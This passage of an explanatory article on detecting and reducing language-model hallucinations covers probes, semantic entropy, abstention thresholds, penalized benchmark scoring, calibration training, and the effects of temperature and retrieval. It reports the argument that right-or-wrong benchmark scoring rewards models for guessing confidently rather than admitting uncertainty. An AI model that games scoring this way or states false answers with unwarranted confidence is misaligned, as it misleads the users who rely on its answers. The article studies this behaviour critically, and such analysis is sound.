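The ranking of methods resembles Tan and colleagues' results. Declining to answer when certainty was low worked well on errors in general but much less well on errors the model made with high certainty, and prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Probes worked almost as well on these high-certainty errors as on errors in general. When the researchers raised the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65%, it beat the existing methods on these errors by 1% to 5%. Models also tended to get different known facts wrong, which helps explain why a second model is useful.

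A stricter threshold catches more of the errors that the model makes with certainty, but it also withholds right answers that the model gives hesitantly. Simhi and colleagues set their threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In initial tests with the natural proportions, where right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, the best threshold was looser and missed more errors.

### Which errors the detectors find

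Kim and colleagues used their rewording test to examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They ran the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used three labels: semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects; confabulations, which no rewording corrects; and expressed uncertainty, where no version of the question gets the right answer and at least one gets a response that expresses doubt.

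The errors were labelled twice, the second time with an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The miss rates in the table are averages across the seven uncertainty-based detectors.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
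| Missed by detectors, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that allowed the model to decline moved nearly nine in ten confabulations into expressed uncertainty. Many confabulations may therefore persist only because nothing in the prompt suggests that declining is acceptable. However, a single admission of doubt under any version of the question was enough to change the label, so the model would not necessarily decline every time.

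Some confabulations remained even when the prompt allowed the model to decline, and the detectors missed about half of them. This figure is rough because there were few such errors and the methods differed widely.

In both rounds, the detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues conclude that detectors' results on existing tests come partly from finding doubt that the model states openly. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" already has a reason to check. A detector can therefore do well overall but poorly on errors that come with no such warning.

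The study's miss rates don't show how often the detectors flagged right answers, which matters because a detector that flagged every answer would miss nothing. The study also applies the label "semantic illusion" loosely. For the typical question in that group, Gemma answered only about one rewording in six correctly and Llama about one in eight, so some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses rather than knowledge.

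Uncertainty signals from the model's activations detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while the model's stated doubt was the least reliable sign of confabulations. Errors were much easier to find than to correct. Of the errors they flagged, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of semantic illusions and 4% of confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is expected if these errors come mostly from gaps in the model's knowledge.

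### When to answer

A confidence score is useful only with a rule for when to act on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive one from the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

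Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make the model answer only above a chosen threshold t, the test should therefore set the cost at:

c = t / (1 − t)

The last column of the table shows the expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
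| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The paper lists the penalty for a mistake at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. At a threshold of 0.9, the model should decline to answer, because one mistake would cancel nine right answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does in practice. A wrong answer in a pub quiz is no worse than a blank, while a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than nine right ones do good.

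### Does ordinary scoring reward guessing?

Most tests of language models correspond to the first row, where a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a small chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for saying "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

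Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first declines to answer and the second guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, the second model leads by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, its score falls to 28, and with a 3-point penalty it falls to −44, while the first model's score stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive the later rounds of training because developers tune models to do well on such tests. The guesses start earlier, with facts such as birthdays that a model can't work out. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after the first round of training. In one trial, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only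 if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy would easily flag this kind of error because the answers are scattered.

The argument's main weakness is that it proves an incentive exists without measuring its effect. Developers can see that a model makes things up and train it to be more cautious, whatever the leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues reply that a more cautious model would look worse on the tests that dominate public comparisons. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which a change in scoring changed how a model behaves.

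Tests that penalize false answers existed before the paper, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the mainstream ones. They accept that any penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but propose stating it in each question. A single model could then do best at every penalty level by answering more questions when the penalty is low and fewer when it is high. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model has to be tuned for one level of caution and will lose points when the penalty calls for a different one.

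Web search does not always remove the need to guess, because searches sometimes fail. When they do, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. The researchers acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is and leave out useful partial answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

### A confident falsehood passes the test

The rule assumes that the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, so a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, and a model is 90% confident in a falsehood. Its expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, so it answers and loses 3. The penalty lowers the model's score but doesn't prevent the error, because the model underestimates its chance of being wrong.

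In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the familiar answer had a probability of 83%, so it would pass a threshold of 75% but fail one of 90%. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% would stop that error, but also every right answer in which the model had 83% confidence.

Whether the rule helps depends on calibration. At a threshold of 0.75, each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 90 are right, it scores 90 − 30 = 60. If its training prior has inflated its confidence and only 60 are right, it scores 60 − 120 = −60, and declining all 100 would have scored higher.

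### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can try to correct inflated confidence by making calibration part of the reward in training. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, in which Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models to state a confidence along with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty described earlier:

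reward = result − (confidence − result)²

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. An ordinary reward averages 0.6 whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. With the penalty, the average reward is 0.24 if the model states 95% confidence and 0.36 if it states 60%, which is the highest average it can get by changing its stated confidence.

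Even with the penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. When its stated confidence equals the true probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², so a bad answer given with accurately low confidence earns less than a better one. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reward training made calibration worse.

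Even perfect calibration doesn't separate true answers from false ones. For example, a model's top answers to 100 questions might all be equally familiar to it, though 70 are true and 30 are popular myths. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the two groups, the best it can learn is to state 70% confidence every time. At a threshold of 0.75 it declines all 100 questions, which prevents 30 false answers but also withholds 70 true ones. At a threshold of 0.5 it answers all 100, including the 30 it gets wrong.

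Training can do better only where the activations differ. Tan and colleagues' probes detected some difference even for repeated errors, so training could help with those too. But their results suggest that the difference is smaller than for scattered errors, so calibration training should help least with the errors that are hardest to detect.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a large test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without documents or web search. They are told that declining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. Another language model then marks each reply as right, partly right,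 wrong or not attempted.

The main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore costs 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' formula. Unlike their proposal, the instructions ask for confidence without stating the penalty. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

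The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are false. The table applies both measures to four hypothetical models, each asked 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
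| Guesses often | 400 | 480 | 120 | 80% | −8 |
| Declines more | 380 | 120 | 500 | 19% | 26 |
| Knows more | 700 | 120 | 180 | 40% | 58 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

The second model has no more knowledge than the first. It cuts its hallucination rate from 80% to 19% by declining to answer questions, but loses 20 right answers. That may well be a good trade for a user. The third model makes as many false statements as the second but has twice the hallucination rate, because there are fewer questions it fails to answer correctly. The last model has a perfect hallucination rate but is useless because it answers no questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test, although even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

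### Current models

The next table shows the same effects in real models. The wrong-answer figures, the net scores of the first two models and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
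| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The first two rows date from November 2025, when only three models scored above zero and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered about half of the questions wrongly even though it was told to answer only if confident, so a general request for caution is evidently not enough to stop a model from guessing. The questions are about real but obscure facts, and the models tested in HalluHard were more likely to guess about such facts than about invented ones.

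Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both gave false answers to about 22% of the questions. Fable 5 gave four times as many right answers, yet its hallucination rate is more than twice as high. Someone who chose between them by that rate alone would pick Haiku, even though it gave just as many false answers and far fewer right ones.

The rate can greatly exaggerate a small difference between models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1 because the newer model attempted more questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose by only about 1.8 percentage points, and right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score stayed level.

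The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy for the best models. Most models score lower on it, so easier questions don't explain Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessors. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to about one question in eight. When it failed to answer correctly, it still made a false statement more than half the time.

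Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can't have memorized much of this material, is next at 8%. Artificial Analysis ranked another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first on an earlier version of the list, with a rate of 1%. Small models can reach such rates by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is impressive only alongside high accuracy.

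The net score also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5's score would fall from 43 to about −1, slightly below that of a model that declined every question, while Fable 5.2 would still score about 43. If the prompt stated the higher penalty, a model should decline more often and lose fewer points, provided its confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong.

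## Using the three methods together

A developer can use all three methods in one system, but they affect one another. A low temperature removes the variation between answers that semantic entropy measures, and a retrieved document can make a model more confident in a false answer.

### Low temperature hides disagreement

At T = 0 a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so semantic entropy is zero for every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. Lowering the temperature only part of the way also shrinks it. If a model names four possible birthplaces for the obscure Portuguese engineer, each a single token, a lower temperature makes it give the most likely name more often, so its answers vary less.

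| Temperature | Lisbon | Porto | Coimbra | Braga | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 23% | 5% | under 1% | 0.73 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 makes the model look more certain without giving it any more information about the engineer. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling at T = 1.

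Raising the sampling temperature further doesn't reliably improve detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) compared 13 ways of detecting false answers on seven question sets, using four models that included GPT-5.4. The most consistent method was a classifier, trained on labelled answers, that combined the spread of meanings with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.63 at T = 0.5 to 0.71 at T = 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46 over the same range.

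The HotpotQA result fits the usual reasoning. As the temperature rose, the share of questions on which all the samples had one meaning fell from 89% to 79%, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, disagreement is a poorer sign of error because a question can have several correct answers. For example, 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct for the number of jurors in a criminal trial, which depends on the jurisdiction. However, the set had only 198 usable questions, and a score of 0.46 is worse than chance, so the classifier may just have learned patterns that did not hold for new questions.

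Even at T = 1, many false answers showed no disagreement between samples. All ten samples formed a single group for 39% of the false answers on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries. Token probabilities helped identify some of these false answers, but 21% to 56% of them, depending on the question set, looked more certain by this measure than the typical right answer. The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated itself exactly, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two summaries that differ in one number have very similar embeddings.

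Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, found a more consistent benefit from higher temperatures. An attention map records how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Probes trained on these maps from three small models detected hallucinations better in answers generated at T = 1 than at T = 0.1. The improvement remained with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers at each temperature, so it did not come from a change in the number of errors. The researchers suggest that errors at high temperatures may be of a different kind, but they do not settle the question.

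If the errors do differ in kind, a better detection score needn't mean that fewer false answers reach the user. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model made 14 sampling slips and 24 prior-driven errors at T = 1, and 30 prior-driven errors at T = 0. Suppose a detector catches 80% of slips and 40% of prior-driven errors at either temperature. It catches 55% of all errors at T = 1 and only 40% at T = 0, but it misses nearly the same number, about 17 at T = 1 and 18 at T = 0. The higher temperature mostly adds errors that are easy to catch, and the model gives eight fewer right answers.

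### Token probabilities don't depend on the setting

Token probabilities can measure uncertainty even at a low temperature, because OpenAI's service, vLLM (a program for running open-weight models) and similar systems usually report the probabilities for T = 1, whatever temperature is set. In the example above, a model running at T = 0 would write "Lisbon" every time, but the software would still report a probability of 40%. When Moslonka and colleagues lowered the temperature of the Falcon 3 10B model from 1 to 0.6, their detector's AUROC changed by less than one percentage point.

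This approach works only if the service returns enough candidates for each token to calculate entropy. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 returned only one. The approach also doesn't help with errors that were already certain at T = 1.

### A document can make a model confident either way

Retrieval affects uncertainty more than temperature does, because it changes the probabilities themselves. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) measured the effect on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and the Arabic-focused Fanar 9B) each answered every question 15 times in each of three conditions: with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a plausible but false version of it written by GPT-4.1 mini.

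Without a passage, the share of right answers varied widely between questions. Correct passages pushed it towards 100% and false ones towards zero, so the models answered consistently in both cases. Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions that a model had mostly answered correctly until it was given the false passage. A model that detected the conflict between the passage and its earlier answers should have become less certain, but all three gave their wrong answers with low uncertainty, often lower than for their earlier right answers. The effect was strongest in Gemma and modest in Fanar.

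One of their examples shows how large the effect can be. When asked who the US president was, Qwen began its answer with "Joe", which was about 116 times as likely as the next most likely token. When first given a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with the first token of "Oliver", which was more than 500,000 times as likely as any other. The main comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because it used the highest-probability tokens in each answer, and an answer copied from a passage will nearly always contain some tokens with very high probability.

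Zhou and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations. Across three models and three question sets, their main probe had an average AUROC of 0.77, against 0.68 for token probability and 0.64 for P(True). But they designed this comparison for answers given without added passages, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch an answer that came from a false passage.

Even irrelevant documents can lower measured uncertainty. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) asked two older models questions with various documents and calculated seven uncertainty measures. The table shows average semantic entropy on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The figures exceed the earlier maximum of 2.30 because this version of semantic entropy uses the answers' probabilities instead of counting the answers.

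| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 5.66 |
| Irrelevant | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Found by a keyword search | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Relevant | 3.19 | 3.26 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document lowered semantic entropy about four-fifths as much as a relevant one. Llama 2's results may help explain this. Its semantic entropy rose slightly when an irrelevant document left its answer unchanged, so the overall fall must have come from questions on which the document changed its answer. The model seems to have taken a new answer from an unrelated text and become more certain of it.

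Uncertainty also tended to fall when retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. With keyword search, Llama 2's semantic entropy on these questions fell from 4.15 to 3.55. Soudani and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores using a separate model that checks whether the document supports the answer. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.06 to 0.09 on three question sets. But the adjustment assumes that the documents are true, so a false answer copied from a false document would look even more certain.

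The way models copy text may partly explain this. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the prompt and continue it the same way. Disabling the five strongest heads made correct answers based on documents less likely and raised entropy, so these heads help a model copy an answer and increase its confidence. The mechanism includes no check on whether the copied text is true, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' results.

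The same heads also lower the model's confidence by activating entropy neurons, which flatten the next-token distribution much as a higher temperature does. A correct answer taken from a document can therefore look uncertain. Kuleshova and colleagues reduced these false alarms by lowering the entropy score when the induction heads were active. On questions with web passages, this raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 for the 13B version.

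Stated confidence can also be unreliable when a model uses retrieval. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model answering from memory with a version trained to use search. On Natural Questions, search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. But on questions that both versions got wrong, search raised average stated confidence from 88% to 95%. Tools that run code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, perhaps because a failed program is a clear sign of error, whereas a search nearly always returns something. *NOVA* (2026) reports average calibration errors above 0.4 for four models answering from retrieved passages.

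Retrieved documents usually lower a model's uncertainty, but they sometimes raise it. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3 8B judged whether answers were correct, first without search results and then with them. The search results lowered its uncertainty on 68% to 85% of items, depending on the question set, and raised it on 14% to 29%, mostly where the sources disagreed or were only partly relevant. Missing documents can also be detected. Moslonka and colleagues had four models answer 50 questions about a company's annual report, with and without the relevant pages, and their trained detector separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. A single false document that reads well is harder to detect, because no information seems to be missing and no other source contradicts it.

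### Searching only when the model is in doubt

Developers can also use uncertainty earlier, to decide whether to search at all. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. The model answers the question without documents.
2. The software calculates the uncertainty of that answer as u = −(1/n) log P(answer | question), where n is the number of tokens.
3. If u is no higher than a chosen threshold, the software keeps the answer.
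4. Otherwise it searches, and the model answers again with the documents.

For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.36 and u is 0.34. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that use other signals, including the model's activations and how well known the subject is.

Several recent studies report that searching only when the model is uncertain reduces the number of searches with little loss of accuracy. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a model searched for 58% of trivia questions and got 95% of the improvement it would have gained by searching for all of them. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and searched when that was low. The model got 41.6% of answers exactly right while searching 48.1% of the time, a better result than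 when it searched for every question. Timing also matters for reasoning models, which can search partway through their work. The method in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) needed about 1.8 searches per question, and searching at random points instead lowered its score by 8.5%.

Such a system can look better than it is when compared with one that always retrieves many passages, since retrieving fewer passages for every question also saves work. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) therefore compares confidence-based retrieval with the best simple rule under the same passage limit. The table shows the results for TriviaQA. In the first row, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In the other rows, the software searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The last column gives the gain over the best simple rule, in percentage points,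 with a limit of two passages per question on average.

| Model and source | Right with no passages | Right with five | Corrected by five | Spoiled by five | Gain from using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, small pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | 1.0 |

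Using the model's confidence to decide when to search helped most where retrieved passages corrected many wrong answers but also spoiled many right ones. If passages rarely do harm, always searching is nearly as good as choosing perfectly, and if they rarely help, never searching is nearly as good. When retrieval was limited to an average of half a passage per question, using confidence improved accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 points across all seven settings the researchers tested.

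Retrieving fewer passages often doesn't save time, because the model must first write an answer without documents. That took nearly as long as retrieving one passage and answering from it. To be faster than always using one passage, the system had to skip the search for 73% to 96% of questions.

Confidence-based retrieval also misses prior-driven errors when the model is confident in them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, 25 of them among the 40 questions on which it is unsure and 5 among the 60 on which it is confident. If the software searches for those 40 and corrects 20 of the 25 errors, 10 errors remain. Confident errors rise from one-sixth of all errors to half, because the software never searched for those questions. A higher confidence threshold would trigger searches for more of them, but to include an error made with 99% confidence, the software would have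 to search for nearly every question. Searching only when the subject is obscure has the same weakness, since training priors are often strongest for familiar subjects.

### Temperature with fixed documents

A low temperature should help once retrieval has made the right answer the most likely one, but the gain may be small if the documents make that answer nearly certain. *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a small study from Old Dominion University, tested this with three easy, three moderate and three hard questions from a machine-learning textbook. Each question always came with the same passages, so only the temperature changed. The researchers generated 30 answers per question at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, or 1,350 in all.

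The answers became more varied as the temperature rose, especially for the hard questions. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.9959 for correctness and 0.9981 for being grounded in the passages. The lost correctness points are equivalent to five or six completely wrong answers among the 1,350. Most of the variation must therefore have been harmless differences in wording or emphasis, which could raise an uncertainty measure based on spread even when the answers are correct.

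Nine questions are too few to support a general rule. Repeating each one 150 times measures the results for that question precisely but adds little information about others. Even if none of nine randomly chosen questions caused errors, as many as 28% of similar questions still could (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The scores also came from a language model, and they were so close to the maximum that they left almost no room for temperature to make a visible difference. The experiment shows that a temperature of 1 need not cause errors when the passages are good. It didn't test passages that were false or missing, or that conflicted with the training prior.

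### Two questions in one pipeline

A system could combine all three methods by first sampling ten answers at T = 1 without documents. If the semantic entropy of those answers is above 0.5, it searches for documents and uses them to produce a final answer at T = 0. It then checks whether the documents support that answer and withholds it if they don't. If the entropy is 0.5 or lower, the system produces the final answer at T = 0 without searching.

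One question asks where the Portuguese engineer was born, which the model doesn't know. The other is the TrapQA question about a physicist without a Nobel Prize, who must be either Einstein or Witten. Suppose the model gives "Einstein" a probability of 97%, even though it knows that Einstein won the prize.

| Step | Engineer's birthplace | Einstein or Witten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples at T = 1 | Lisbon three times, seven other towns once each | Einstein ten times |
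| Semantic entropy | 1.97 | 0 |
| Search | Finds a biography | Doesn't run |
| Answer at T = 0 | Évora (right) | Einstein (wrong) |
| Check against documents | Passes | Doesn't run |

In the engineer example, the methods support one another. Retrieving the biography raised the probability of "Évora" from 1% to about 50% in the earlier calculation. The model would still be wrong about half the time at T = 1, but at T = 0 it answers "Évora" every time. Measuring semantic entropy again after retrieval would be a mistake, because ten new samples might include five for Évora, two for Lisbon and one each for three other towns. That gives an entropy of 1.36, and the system would withhold a correct answer. Checking the answer against the biography avoids this.

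The result depends on the search. If it finds nothing about the engineer and the model answers "Lisbon" anyway, the final check should catch the error. If it finds a page about another engineer of the same name who was born in Porto, the model will probably answer "Porto", and the check will pass because the page supports that answer. The error then comes from the wrong document instead of the model's training priors.

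For the physicist, no step corrects the error. All ten samples would agree about three times in four, and one different answer would raise the entropy only to 0.33, still too low to trigger a search. Setting the temperature to zero then removes the 3% chance of the right answer.

Retrieval could have corrected this error. If the two scientists' profiles favoured Witten by 1,000 to 1, they would raise his probability from 3% to 97%, and the model would then always give the right answer at T = 0. Searching for every question, regardless of confidence, would also remove the need for the ten samples, but it would expose every answer to bad documents, which spoiled many right answers in Dong and colleagues' Wikipedia test.
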